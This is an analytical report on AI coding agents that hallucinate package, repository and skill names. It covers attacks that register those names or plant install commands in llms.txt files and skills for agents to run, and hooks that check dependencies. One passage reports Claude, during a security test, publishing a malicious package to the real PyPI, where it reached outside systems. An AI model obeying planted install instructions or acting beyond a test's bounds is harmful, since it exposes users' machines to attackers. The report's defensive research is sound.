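Yes, but this seems to be uncommon for ordinary packages. In the few measurements of working agents, the agents invented names in 0% to about 3% of cases. They do much worse with repositories and skills, partly because they often skip the lookup and a web search can seem to confirm a wrong name.

### How an agent corrects an invented name

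Suppose an agent needs a package for forwarding web requests and invents a name for it. It runs `pip install` with that name, and the command fails because PyPI has no such package. The harness passes the error message to the model, which can try another name, search for the right one or write the function itself. The agent can repeat this until something works, so it usually fixes the mistake before the user sees it.

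Park (2025), a report for the security company Trend Micro also called *Slopsquatting*, gives a real example. OpenAI's Deep Research wrote a small web application that crashed, then recommended installing `starlette-reverse-proxy` to fix the crash. The install failed because PyPI had no package of that name.

This correction works only while the name is free. If somebody has registered it, the same command succeeds and the agent sees no error.

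| Agent's mistake | Result of `pip install` | When the agent finds out |
|---|---|---|
| It tries a name that nobody has registered | Fails | At once |
| It writes such a name in the manifest but installs nothing | No result yet | When someone installs from the manifest |
| It tries an invented name that somebody has since registered | Succeeds | Possibly never |
| It picks a real package that does something else | Succeeds | When the code needs a function that the package lacks |

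For security, the agent's first attempt to install a package matters more than the finished project. An agent that corrects a wrong package name leaves a correct manifest, but if somebody had registered the wrong name, the first attempt would have installed that person's code. A study that checks only finished manifests misses these failed attempts.

### Trend Micro's early tests

Park used a model to write 100 requests for Python web applications. Each request had to combine at least four areas, such as login and live messaging, and call for libraries released in the previous 12 months. Eleven models without agent tools answered them. The models usually invented no package names, but occasionally invented two to four at a time.

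Park then ran the ten requests that had produced the most invented names by hand in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. Claude Code and Codex CLI invented about half as many names as the plain models, and Cursor invented the fewest. Cursor had three extra tool servers for documentation, step-by-step planning and web search. Park describes this as validation against a live index, but none of the three servers was a PyPI lookup.

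The halving is weak evidence that tools help. Park chose the ten requests because the plain models had done badly on them. Some of those bad results were probably chance, so a second run without tools might have gone better too. The counting may also have favoured the agents. For the plain models, Park took names from import lines and counted `opentelemetry` as hallucinated, although it is the correct import for the package `opentelemetry-api`. The agents' lists seem to contain package names instead.

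A bigger problem is that some requests named libraries that do not exist. Park prints five agent results containing 11 missing packages, and eight of those names came from the requests. One request told Codex to use Nebula, StarDB, AuthFusion and WaveSocket. Codex listed all four, although none were on PyPI.

Models readily accept a false name from a user. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models went along with a user who asked for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, an npm package that does not exist. Sharma and colleagues asked Claude Code to add a non-existent Java package without looking it up, and it edited the manifest as asked. This may well happen in ordinary use, since users can misremember names, but accepting a false name is a different failure from inventing one unprompted.

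Trend Micro's web summary of the tests describes two ways agents fail. In "context-gap filling", an agent has no package for a job and joins suitable words into a name. In "surface-form mimicry", it makes up a name that follows a familiar naming convention. Park illustrates the first with examples such as joining `wave` and `socket`, but WaveSocket was already in the request, so the model that wrote the requests had invented it.

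When asked for a recent monitoring library, Claude Code listed `opentelemetry-instrumentation-litestar`, which follows the naming pattern of real packages but was not on PyPI. Cursor mistakenly listed the npm plugin `serverless-python-requirements` as a Python package.

### Newer evidence on packages

The most direct measurement comes from an attack study, *Harmless Yet Harmful* (Hsu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether an instruction file could make agents invent more packages. In the control runs, which used a harmless skill from a public marketplace, Claude Code ran an install command for a package missing from PyPI in 3.33% of cases, OpenHands in 1.11% and OpenCode in 1.05%.

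These percentages would fit three cases in 90, one in 90 and one in 95. If the counts are that small, the ranking of the three means little, because three cases in 90 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 9%. The study's default model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, is also old, so the results may not apply to current models.

These figures also don't clearly show that tools reduce the problem. With the harmless skill but no tools, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B invented a package in 3.53% of its answers to the study's default set of requests, which is close to Claude Code's rate but higher than those of the other two agents.

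Schipper searched the transcripts of his own coding agents from August 2026 and found 121 install commands with 34 different package names. Only one name was missing from the registries, and it belonged to a package he had written himself and never published. This is the only record here of an agent's everyday work, but it covers one developer. With no invented names in a sample of 34, the true rate could still be as high as about 8%.

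The most recent evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues' runs with Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When an agent did not declare the package that a task was built around, it declared no dependency at all, so no invented or mistaken name replaced the intended package in a finished manifest. That is encouraging, but the tasks involved the ten most-downloaded packages in each ecosystem, whose names are the easiest to remember. The study gives no rate of invented names and does not report the names that agents tried and then dropped.

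### Agents that skip the search

Agents make far more mistakes with GitHub repositories. A repository's address consists of an owner and a name, but people often ask an agent to "clone" (copy) a repository by name alone, so the agent has to supply the owner. An attacker could register an address that agents are likely to invent and put harmful instructions there, which *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls "adversarial hallusquatting".

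The researchers first asked six models without tools for the command to clone each of 15 repositories, 100 times per model. The answers gave the wrong owner 92.4% of the time for ten popular repositories created in 2025, but 0.9% of the time for five famous ones created between 2013 and 2018. The models had presumably seen the old addresses many times in training and had never seen most of the new ones.

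The 92.4% figure is weak evidence about packages, because the researchers chose repositories that were too new for most of the models to know and left half of the address out of the request. A user who asks for a package by its registered name gives the agent everything it needs to find it.

The table shows how much the rate changed once the models could search the web. It covers the ten recent repositories and counts only runs that produced a usable address.

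| Harness and model | Runs with a web search | Wrong address |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor CLI, Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 0% |
| Cursor CLI, two Gemini 3 models and two GPT-5 models | 59% to 99% | 1.5% to 8% |
| Cursor CLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 71.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 15% | 82% |

All of these agents could search, but some rarely did. Sonnet 4.5 was wrong every time it did not search and never wrong when it did.

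The wording of the request also affected whether an agent searched, in ways a user has no reason to expect. When told to "clone" one of five repositories, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs and gave a wrong address in 12%. When asked to "print a shell command to clone" the same repositories, it searched in 2% of runs and gave a wrong address in 98%. Sonnet 4.5 searched more often with the second wording.

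Across all the wordings that Spira and colleagues tried in Cursor CLI, 93.4% of addresses were correct when the agent searched and 0.9% when it didn't. The agents decided when to search, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the gap is so large that searching very probably caused most of it. Searching did not always help. For one repository that shares its name with another project, agents gave wrong answers about half the time when asked a question such as where to find it.

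These rates describe first attempts. Spira and colleagues recorded the clone commands without executing them, so an agent that gave a non-existent address never saw the error that might have led it to search.

### Searches that confirm the wrong thing

Skills, the reusable instruction files that agents load, have their own registries. Spira and colleagues asked the assistant OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install 14 skills by their displayed names, ten times each. In 127 of 140 trials, it requested a name that was not in the registry.

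The team chose skills whose names were likely to cause trouble, so this rate is not typical. Some had a displayed name quite unlike the registered one; the skill shown as "Google Calendar", for instance, is registered as `gcalcli-calendar`. In other cases the assistant dropped a word such as "skill" from the name, apparently because its installation instructions used that word so often. These errors are distortions of real names rather than inventions.

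In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent 15,000 requests for a suitable skill to eight agents and four plain models. All eight agents and three of the plain models could search the web, and the researchers told them to search first. On average, 36.9% of the distinct skill names from agents and 36.0% of those from plain models did not exist.

Web search failed here because finding results for a name doesn't show that anyone has published a skill with that name. A model might turn a request about files into the name `file-system-operations`, and a search for that phrase returns plenty of results because file operations are a real subject. The same can happen with packages, and only a registry lookup settles whether a name exists.

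Yuan and colleagues' averages count each distinct name once, however often a system recommends it, so they don't measure the share of recommendations that were invented. Claude Code recommended nothing for 90.9% of the requests. For the rest, about 1,365, it gave only 234 distinct names, of which 81 (34.6%) did not exist. If each invented name came up only once, about 6% of the answers that named a skill contained one. The true share could be higher if some invented names came up repeatedly.

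The study's totals also conflict. The invented names listed for the 12 systems add up to 18,338. Elsewhere, the study reports 5,669 distinct invented names, 92.8% of which each came from only one system, so the counts for the 12 systems would add up to only about 6,200. If the smaller total is what remained after the full check, the published rates could be about three times too high.

Skills are a hard test because the standard for them appeared in December 2025, after most of these models' training had ended, whereas PyPI and npm packages have appeared in training text for years. It may be fairer to compare skills with brand-new packages than with popular ones.

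### Real packages that are the wrong ones

An agent can also install a real package that does not do what the user needs. In the earlier example, `tabula` is an old formatter for text tables, while the PDF tool is `tabula-py`.

An existence check passes for `tabula` because the registry has a package with that name, but the check can't show whether it is the package the user wanted. Pip installs it without an error, and `import tabula` also succeeds because both packages provide a module called `tabula`. The first error appears when the code uses `read_pdf`, a function that only the PDF tool has.

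Even then, installing `tabula-py` may not fix the problem, because it conflicts with `tabula` if both are installed. Users should uninstall `tabula` first, according to tabula-py's *FAQ*. An agent that reads the documentation can recover, but by then it has already installed and imported a stranger's code.

Schipper lists similar cases. On PyPI, the `haystack` package searches a program's memory for data structures, while the framework for building applications on language models is `haystack-ai`. The `faiss` package has had one release, in 2019, and the maintained version of that search library is `faiss-cpu`.

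Registries are now so full that almost any plausible word may pass a check that the package exists. Schipper's script mistakenly treated three ordinary words from the agents' prose, "installation", "both" and "binaries", as package names, and packages with all three names existed.

Hallucination rates don't count wrong names that match a real package, and Trend Micro's tests contain a likely example. One request was for a "Voila framework" to send live messages, and Cursor listed `voila`. Park counts it as found, but `voila` turns Jupyter notebooks into web applications. As registries grow, more wrong names will happen to match a package, so the measured rate could fall even if agents make just as many mistakes.

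It is unclear how common such mistakes are. According to Schipper, half of the names that Raj and Sahu's detector flagged as hallucinated were already on PyPI. That figure cannot be applied to current agents, because the detector can also flag good packages and was checking a small model without agent tools.

### An experiment that would settle the rate

There is very little evidence on current agents. For packages, it consists of a few control runs that may have used an old model, one developer's transcripts and 60 tasks about very popular packages. None of it reliably shows how often agents get package names wrong in ordinary use.

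A good experiment would give current agents realistic tasks without naming any packages. The researchers would know which packages suit each task, and some of those packages would be new or obscure. Each model would attempt every task both with and without tools. The researchers would log every package name in the install commands and manifests, including failed attempts, and check each name against the registry as it stood at that moment. They could then report separately how often agents first tried a name that wasn't in the registry, how often such a name remained at the end, and how often agents installed a real but unsuitable package.

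Such a study would also have to be large. If the true rate is about 1%, researchers need roughly 1,500 independent tasks to measure it to within half a percentage point, and repeated runs of the same 60 tasks would not count as independent. Sharma and colleagues have published the transcripts of all 720 of their runs, so an easier first step would be to search those for failed installs.

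## How does an outsider profit from an agent's honest mistake?

An outsider can break into a website through a flaw in an old component that an agent chose, or register a package under a name that agents tend to invent and wait for an agent to install it. Chen described and tested both routes in February 2026. Later experiments showed that agents inside large companies install packages that strangers have registered under previously unclaimed names. There is much less evidence that anyone has lost data or money this way.

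### Two routes to a victim

An N-day vulnerability is a publicly disclosed flaw that remains exploitable wherever nobody has installed the fix. Attackers can learn which releases have the flaw from the same advisory that warns developers. They can then scan the internet for sites running those releases and try the flaw on each, without knowing whether an agent built the site. Agents could make this easier by repeatedly choosing the same release, as the models in Wang and colleagues' test often did, because one exploit could then work on many unrelated sites.

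To exploit an invented package name, an attacker has to register it before an agent tries to install it. The attacker asks a model typical programming questions, checks which of the packages it names don't exist, registers some of them and uploads malicious code. When a user's agent later invents one of the same names, it installs the attacker's package. Churilov puts the cost of collecting his 199,840 answers at about $1,160. They contained 2,282 distinct invented names, which works out to roughly 50 cents per name. Registration is free, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews a newcomer's first upload.

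| | Flaw in an old component | Invented package name |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's preparation | An exploit for a published flaw | A malicious package under the right name |
| What the attacker reaches first | The live site and its data | The developer's machine or a build server |
| What else must happen | The site goes online and exposes the flaw | An agent repeats the name exactly |
| What stops further harm | Upgrading the component | Removing the package from the registry, though machines that ran it stay compromised |

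Attackers have long registered misspellings of popular packages to catch people's typing errors. Chen argues that models are easier targets because their errors are more predictable than people's typos. An agent may also install an unfamiliar package before anyone has seen its name and had a chance to look it up.

### What Xuanwu Lab tested

Chen's team tested one model, which he calls Model A. He says it came close to the best models on benchmarks and was among the five most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. He does not name it, so nobody else can repeat the tests.

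When Model A wrote a `requirements.txt` file for a Python web project, the file almost always included package versions from 2023 or earlier. The team then had an agent build and deploy a complete web application in a widely used coding environment. The agent chose a component with a critical SQL injection flaw, which an attacker could have used to remotely steal data from the site's database. The test ran in a controlled environment, so no real site was at risk.

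The experiment shows that an ordinary request can produce an exploitable site, but not how often this happens, because Chen describes one application and does not say how many the team built. An attacker may also find easier ways in. Deng and colleagues audited live applications and found far more flaws in the applications' own code than supply chain failures.

Chen reports that Model A invented package names in up to 40% of cases for some unusual requests, the highest rate in any of his scenarios. He does not say how many requests this covered, so the figure could come from four answers in ten or 400 in 1,000. He also says the invented names followed a few patterns, which matters more to an attacker than the exact rate.

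The team registered one of the package names Model A often invented. Because an agent may pin a version along with the name, the team published several version numbers the model was likely to write. They uploaded only metadata, with no code to run. In 20 days the package had more than 500 downloads, not counting those by mirror servers, which copy whole registries. The team then deleted every version but kept the name so that no attacker could take it.

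Chen says the invented package's 500 downloads came to nearly a thousandth of the "original" package's total, which implies that the original had at least half a million downloads in the same period. If the two names are similar, some of the 500 downloads may have come from people who misremembered the original's name. Others could have come from security scanners or a few automated builds that fetched the package every day. Chen says that unused packages had far fewer downloads, which suggests some real demand for the invented name, but he links none of the downloads to an agent.

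The same article also introduces Atuin, his lab's plugin for blocking these mistakes. That conflict of interest makes the missing sample sizes more important, though it is no reason to doubt that the downloads happened.

### Why downloads do not prove that agents installed a package

Automated systems download new packages even if nobody wants them. The security company Sophos describes an incident first documented by Anthropic. During a security test, Claude found a document that told developers to install a package missing from PyPI. Claude created a malicious package with that name to attack the test environment, but uploaded it to the real PyPI. Within about an hour, it had reached 15 real systems outside the test. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to examine them.

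People also download these packages. According to DZone, a researcher named Lanyado registered an empty package on PyPI under the name `huggingface-cli`, a command that models had mistaken for a package. It was downloaded more than 30,000 times within three months. That count includes anyone who followed the README of a public Alibaba repository, into which the company had pasted the wrong install command.

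The JavaScript package `react-codeshift` is a better-documented case. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes claiming the name on npm for the security company Aikido on January 14, 2026. By then, 237 GitHub repositories referred to it. DZone reverses the order, reporting that the name spread after he registered it.

Eriksen traced the name to a single commit from October 17, 2025, which added 47 skills written by a language model, apparently without human review. At least two of them contained instructions for agents to run `npx react-codeshift`. The npx command downloads a package if it is not already on the machine, then runs its program. About 100 copies of the repository kept the file in its original place, one user copied it into more than 30 repositories, and someone translated it into Japanese.

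A model therefore had to invent the name only once. Every agent that later loaded one of these skills would read the wrong command and could run it. This still counts as ordinary use, because whoever published the skills was not trying to mislead anyone.

The package had about 74 downloads on the first day and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five. Eriksen says an unclaimed name normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from mirrors and scanners, and none after that, so he concludes that the later downloads came from agents. The comparison with other unclaimed names makes this more convincing than a raw total would. But his conclusion rests on 12 downloads, and downloads by people who copied the command from a skill would look the same. He also notes that npx asks for confirmation before it downloads a package, and that most people press "y".

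### Wrong names in companies' own documentation

Documentation can also name packages that nobody has published. In another post, Aikido describes how Eriksen followed a project's instructions and got an error because the package `mikro-orm-esm` did not exist. He then looked for similar cases, found dozens on npm, and claimed 14 of the names.

The best evidence that agents install such packages comes from a larger study of this kind, which examined `llms.txt` files. Websites use these files to describe themselves to AI agents, often with setup commands. Alon Hertz and others at Pandex collected the files from the sites of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. They found 8,565 files on 6,214 live domains, with at least 237 references to packages, domains or subdomains that anyone could claim, according to 三村 (2026) in *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク 未登録パッケージを正規文書が指示、Fortune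 500環境でコード実行を確認*.

TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that 120 of 8,265 files contained such a reference. Those 120 files were each on a different site, which amounts to about 2% of the domains. The likely causes include renamed and abandoned packages and copying errors as well as text that a language model made up, so this is not a hallucination rate.

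*Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the packages spanned six registries. The expired web addresses are just as dangerous, because some setup instructions download a script from an address and run it immediately.

Hertz registered some of the unclaimed package names and published harmless packages that sent him a message when somebody installed them. By 三村's account, the first message arrived within four minutes, from what Hertz identified as the network of a Fortune 500 company. A message from a second such company followed within the hour, and messages from a few dozen more came later.

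Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, says that the packages also recorded which process had started each install. These records, which download statistics can't provide, pointed to Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. Without them, a scanner would be the obvious explanation for a time as short as four minutes.

Outsiders cannot check the results with the companies, because Hertz has withheld their names while they fix the problem. The messages also don't show what share of agents that read a wrong command run it. In separate tests with five model configurations and two command-line agents, some agents given only a vendor's name found the official documentation themselves and installed the unclaimed package it named.

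| Name registered | What the registrant recorded | Evidence that agents were responsible |
|---|---|---|
| `huggingface-cli` | Over 30,000 downloads in three months | None, and a public README contained the same wrong command |
| One of Model A's invented names | Over 500 downloads in 20 days, without mirrors | Only that unused packages had far fewer |
| `react-codeshift` | About 74 downloads on the first day, then one to four a day | The pattern of downloads |
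| Names from `llms.txt` files | Messages from a few dozen companies | The process that started each install |

During this work, Hertz found that somebody else had already used the trick. Documentation for Clerk, a service that handles logins for websites, told agents to run a command without making clear which package contained it. A third party had registered a package on npm under the command's name. The package appears to be `clerk-next-fix-auth-protection`, which the public vulnerability database OSV lists in *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), an entry from July 24. The listed package contained scripts for npm to run before and after installation, but no other working code.

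Those scripts sent the user's name, the computer's name, the current folder and the time to an outside server, according to Mondoo's copy of the record, which describes the package as a reconnaissance probe. The registrant could have been preparing an attack or collecting proof for a bug report. Clerk has since corrected its documentation to name the real package, `@clerk/eslint-plugin`.

Under npm 12's new default, an ordinary install would skip such scripts. The default helps less with npx, which is meant to run the package's program, because an attacker could put the malicious code in that program.

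### How often outsiders register invented names

Few of the names that models invent have been registered so far. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented in April 2026, someone had registered 25 (1.1%) by early November. The name `react-codeshift` also stayed unregistered for almost three months, even though it appeared in hundreds of public repositories.

One of the 25 packages contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty. The remaining 22 had files that Churilov did not inspect, and he does not guess at their purpose. Some may be legitimate projects, since a plausible name that a model generates may also appeal to a developer.

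Churilov also tested, by accident, whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. On April 29 he privately sent PyPI and Socket his list of names that all five models had invented. A day later the list went into his public repository by mistake and stayed there until November 7. Over that period, people registered one of the 104 published names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones (1.1%). In the main comparison, which matched names by length and by how often models had invented them, people registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones.

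Churilov therefore found no detectable effect of publishing the names, but the study could reliably detect only a very large one, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5% in the share of names registered. Few people may have noticed the list, since the archived copy had 20 downloads and one person made a public copy of the repository. The result is therefore little evidence of what would happen if the same names appeared on a popular website. The one published name that someone registered was among 13 printed in the paper itself, and the package was empty.

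Models also generate package names that attackers have used before. At least 23 of the names in Churilov's data had hosted malware that the registries later removed, 13 on npm and ten on PyPI. The 2,282 invented names don't include these, because they had belonged to real packages. Churilov calls such names natural targets for slopsquatting. The 13 on npm seem less natural targets, because npm has put its own placeholder under each name, so an outsider cannot simply register it again.

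### A rough estimate of the risk

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a package that a model mentions would be malware under an invented name.

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Package mentions that name an invented package | 4% | Churilov's five models, which ranged from 3.6% to 5.0% |
| Invented names that someone registers | 1.1% | 25 of 2,282 in about six months |
| Registrations that are malicious | 4% | 1 of 25 |

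Multiplying the first two values gives the share of mentions that match a newly registered package of any kind, about 4 in 10,000. Multiplying that by the third gives the share that match a malicious package, about 2 in 100,000. At that rate, an individual developer would rarely encounter a malicious match, but a million mentions would include about 18.

The first value comes from models without tools. If agents try an invented name in only 1% of cases, which is within the range of the few measurements of working agents, the result falls to about 0.4 in 100,000. The estimate also assumes that every mention leads to an install, although an import line alone installs nothing. And it assumes that the malicious package stays available, but npm removed the one Churilov found.

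The share of malicious registrations is the least certain value because it depends on a single case. One in 25 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, and that range alone puts the estimate anywhere from about 0.04 to 9 in 100,000. If any of the 22 uninspected packages is malicious, the true figure is higher than 1 in 25.

The calculation also multiplies a share of mentions by a share of distinct names, which is correct only if the registered names come up about as often as the rest. A competent attacker would choose the names that models invent most often. Excluding the four `@ember/` names, which outsiders cannot register, the names that all five models invented came up an average of 25.5 times each, compared with 1.7 for names outside the shared list.

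If an attacker registered ten typical names from the shared list, those names would account for about 4% of all invented mentions, or about 160 in every 100,000 package mentions, roughly 90 times the estimate above. The attacker might not get that far, because PyPI already blocks many of the names on Churilov's original list and the registries could remove the packages once somebody reported them. There is also no sign in the registration data that anyone has tried this, since only one of the 104 shared names was registered and that package was empty. Still, the estimate is low more because attackers have done little so far than because the attack would be hard.

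### From near misses to confirmed harm

None of these studies documents a loss that began with an invented package name. The nearest case is a second-hand account in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026). An engineer at the software company Softjourn was about to install a package that a coding agent had recommended. According to this account, the model had made up the name, and an attacker had already registered it and uploaded malware. The company requires staff to check every package that an AI recommends, and the engineer stopped after finding that the repository was only a few days old and had almost no downloads. If the agent had web search, it could instead have found the new package online, in which case the attacker had invented the name.

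ReversingLabs reports a case that did compromise a user. A commit generated by an AI agent added a malicious package to a program that trades cryptocurrency automatically. The package appeared to encode data and check hashes, but it also sent out any passwords and keys it found, which gave the attackers access to the user's wallets. A hacking group known as Famous Chollima had planted the package to lure coding agents, so the case belongs with the attacks outside ordinary use.

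Chen describes a simulated break-in through an old component, but he does not connect any real break-in to a version that an agent chose. That connection would be hard to establish even if such break-ins were common. An investigator can usually identify the flawed release, but the manifest rarely shows whether an agent or a person picked it. Malware under an invented package name can also go unnoticed, because the install succeeds and the agent continues its task.

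## Which checks stop these failures, and what do they miss?

The most effective check in the published tests looks up each dependency in the registry before the agent writes it into the manifest. It corrected more than 90% of the outdated versions that two agents chose. But once somebody has registered a package name that the agent invented, a lookup can't show whether that person is an attacker. Later checks can use more information, such as newly published flaws, but by then the agent has usually installed the package and run its code.

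### Instructions to the model

Standing instructions take almost no effort to add. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) publishes sample instructions for coding assistants to avoid adding dependencies that may be hallucinated, install libraries with the language's official package manager, prefer the latest stable release, and pin GitHub Actions to a commit hash. OpenSSF says it based the advice on expert opinion and the literature, and it invites experiments.

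A model working from memory cannot follow the first of these instructions, because it cannot tell which names it has invented. Telling the agent to use the package manager is more promising, since commands such as `cargo add` look up the latest release. Sharma and colleagues think that an instruction to always use `cargo add` could have prevented the outdated versions in their Cargo runs, but they did not test it, and an agent may ignore it.

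OpenSSF's instruction to use version ranges or exact versions could backfire. In PinTrace, models wrote versions with known flaws in more tasks when they had to specify a version for every import. The instruction is safer for an agent that looks up the versions first.

Wang and colleagues repeated PinTrace's inline test but told the models to avoid versions with known CVEs. GPT-5.4 improved the most, with the share of library uses that had a vulnerable version falling from 40.5% to 38.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 38.6% to 46.6%.

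The instruction did change what some models wrote. On a separate set of programming tasks, the share of answers that installed and passed an automatic check rose from 16% to 38% for Sonnet and from 33% to 60% for Kimi-K2.5. These models probably switched to newer releases, which are more likely to install on a current version of Python, but could not tell which releases had flaws.

### Supplying versions and package names

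Giving the models the right version numbers worked much better. Wang and colleagues added a list to the prompt that gave, for each library, the most recent release with no known flaw, or the release with the fewest known flaws if every release had one. Flawed versions made up 10% to 22% of library uses with the list, depending on the model, down from 33% to 46% without it. Compatibility improved even more, from 16% to 90% for Sonnet. Adding documentation for the chosen releases made little further difference.

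Some of the remaining flaws were unavoidable because some libraries had no clean release. Wang and colleagues attribute other flaws to libraries missing from the list, which the models had added on their own. This problem would occur more often with everyday tools, because they have no advance list of the libraries an agent will choose.

Giving models package names had mixed results. Djire and colleagues tested seven ways to reduce invented names in eight small open models without retraining them. Five changed how the model selects each piece of text, and one had the model review and revise its own answer. The seventh, retrieval, searched the registry for five packages related to the request and added them to the prompt.

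Djire and colleagues report in their abstract that retrieval lowered the rate of invented names in 18 of 32 combinations of model and language, but their detailed results show a lower rate in 24. Retrieval had the lowest rate of any method in 19 combinations. On average, it cut the rate from 29.7% to 18.1%. In JavaScript, however, it raised the rate for seven of the eight models, including from 34% to 61% for the smallest Gemma model. They suspect a problem with their npm index or search settings. Retrieval can therefore lead to more invented names if the search returns poor results.

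A model can also avoid inventing names by suggesting fewer packages, so Djire and colleagues measured usefulness as well. For each task, they compiled a reference set from the package that the task was based on and others with similar descriptions. Precision, P, is the share of the suggested packages that are in the set, and recall, R, is the share of the set that the model suggested. The usefulness score is 2PR / (P + R), and a model that suggests no packages scores zero. If a model suggests four packages and two of them are in a reference set of five, its precision is 50%, its recall is 40% and its score is 44%.

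By this measure, the simplest method, always choosing the most likely next piece of text, had the best balance. It lowered the average rate of invented names to 25.6% and gave the highest usefulness scores. Three of the more elaborate methods did not lower the average rate. The ranking leaves out retrieval, so retrieval's effect on usefulness is still unknown.

Djire and colleagues also told the models to install packages with made-up names, as a user who misremembers a name might. Retrieval cut the share of non-existent packages in one Gemma model's Python answers from 77% to 11%. In Ruby, no method brought any model below 55%. These models have at most eight billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger models in current agents.

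*PackMonitor* (2026) describes a check meant to eliminate invented package names by monitoring names as the model generates them. Such checks require control over how the model generates text, which customers of commercial models generally don't have.

### A hook before the manifest reaches the disk

An agent can ignore retrieved information, but a hook can stop it from acting on a mistake. A hook is a program, supplied by the user, that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before each tool call. If the hook blocks a call, the model receives the hook's message instead of the usual result and can try again.

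YUL, the tool by Sharma and colleagues, reads each manifest the agent is about to write and looks up every dependency in it. It accepts a dependency only if the package exists and the declared version or range allows the latest stable release.

| Agent's declaration | Registry entry | YUL's response |
|---|---|---|
| `numpy==1.26.4` | Latest release is 2.5.4 | Blocks it and suggests 2.5.4 |
| `pandas<3` | Latest release is 3.0.6 | Blocks it and suggests `>=3.0.6,<4.0.0` |
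| `numpyfast` | No such package | Blocks it and asks for a real package |
| `pandas>=2` | Latest release is 3.0.6 | Accepts it |

If one manifest contains the first three declarations, YUL rejects the file until the agent has fixed all of them. The model cannot change the result by arguing for its edit. YUL blocked Claude Code's attempt to add the non-existent Java package that the researchers had asked for.

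YUL also checks install commands that name a version, such as `npm install react@19.3.1`. It allows commands without a version, because the installer will fetch the latest release anyway. YUL therefore does not intervene if an agent invents a package name and runs `pip install numpyfast`. If somebody has registered that name, their code may run. A registered name would also pass YUL's manifest check, which would require the registrant's latest release.

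YUL also doesn't consult a vulnerability database, so it removes a known flaw only if the latest release has fixed it. The hook that Bagmar and Saraf built checks for known flaws, but it accepts outdated versions that have no known flaws. It also reads only `pip install` commands, so it would miss a version that an agent writes into a GitHub Actions workflow.

### Where YUL failed

With YUL installed, Claude Opus 5.5 first wrote a stale version in 42 runs and ended on the latest release in 39 of them (93%). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first wrote a stale version in 54 runs and ended on the latest release in 52 (96%). More than half of these corrections were in GitHub Actions, where both agents almost always started with an old version. In the other ecosystems, YUL corrected 10 of Opus's 13 stale runs and all 25 of DeepSeek's.

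Two of the five failures came from a gap in how YUL reads manifests. Cargo lets a project list dependencies for one operating system in a separate table. YUL does not read these tables, and Opus put an old version range in one. A better parser would fix this. Some Python projects are harder to check because they build their dependency list by running code in `setup.py`. In one run, DeepSeek added a package with the line `TEST_REQUIRES.append("mock")`, which YUL cannot interpret without running the program.

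In another failure, Opus kept an old version because the project needed it for compatibility. In some of the runs that YUL corrected, the agent may have had an equally good reason to keep an old version. Without YUL, both agents had chosen old Kotlin releases for a project that had to run on Java 7. With YUL, all 22 of DeepSeek's stale Maven runs ended on the latest release. If those runs included the Java 7 project, YUL moved it to a release that probably does not support Java 7. Sharma and colleagues count a run as corrected if it ends on the latest release, whether or not the project still works.

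Forced upgrades are riskier in existing projects, where they can break working code. *Update from Hell* (2026) gave agents an hour to upgrade a dependency in a real repository and repair whatever broke. It found that this remains difficult even for the strongest combinations of model and harness. A hook could let an agent keep an old version if the agent gives a reason. But DeepSeek once chose an old database driver "for predictability", so the hook would also need a way to check whether the reason is good enough.

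The last two failures happened because DeepSeek mistook a correct message for an attack. YUL told it to use version 7 of a GitHub Action, which was newer than its training data. DeepSeek reasoned that "v7 doesn't exist" and that the message could be a prompt injection. It raised similar suspicions in 9 of its 30 GitHub Actions runs and in two Maven runs, though it usually accepted the correction in the end.

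How the harness presents the message may explain much of this. OpenCode, which ran DeepSeek, returns YUL's text as an error from the file-writing tool without identifying its source. Claude Code, which ran Opus, labels the text as coming from a hook and has built-in instructions to treat such feedback as coming from the user. Opus never expressed suspicion. Each model ran in only one harness, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the harness from that of the model.

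DeepSeek's caution is reasonable in principle, because an attacker could plant a similar message to make an agent switch to a malicious commit. A harness should therefore identify the source of a hook's message, and the message could tell the agent how to verify the release. In some runs, DeepSeek compared the suggested hashes with the official tags on GitHub without being told to, and then accepted them.

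### Replacing a dependency silently

Atuin, the plugin from Chen's lab, avoids this back-and-forth with the model because it can correct a dependency without telling the agent. Before the agent writes a manifest or runs an install command, Atuin checks the packages against its own databases of components and known risks. It allows harmless actions and silently replaces a risky version or an invented name if it can. If it can't, it prompts the agent to try again. If it detects malware, it blocks the action and raises an alert.

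In Chen's demonstration, an agent tries to write a `requirements.txt` with Django 4.2.7 and an invented package. Atuin changes Django to the latest secure version, replaces the invented name with a real one, and lets the agent continue. Chen gives no success rate, so readers can't compare Atuin's performance with YUL's.

Silently replacing a flawed version saves time, but the agent may keep writing code for the version it originally chose. This matters most when the replacement is a different major version, as it usually had to be for the flawed versions in PinTrace. If the code then fails, the agent may look for the bug in the wrong place.

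Replacing a name is riskier still, because the tool has to guess which package the agent meant. The invented name `react-codeshift`, for example, could mean either `react-codemod` or `jscodeshift`. If the tool guesses wrong, the installation succeeds and the agent doesn't get the error that would have prompted it to search. The code may also import the invented name. Because many users would rely on the same database, one wrong entry could put an unsuitable package into many projects.

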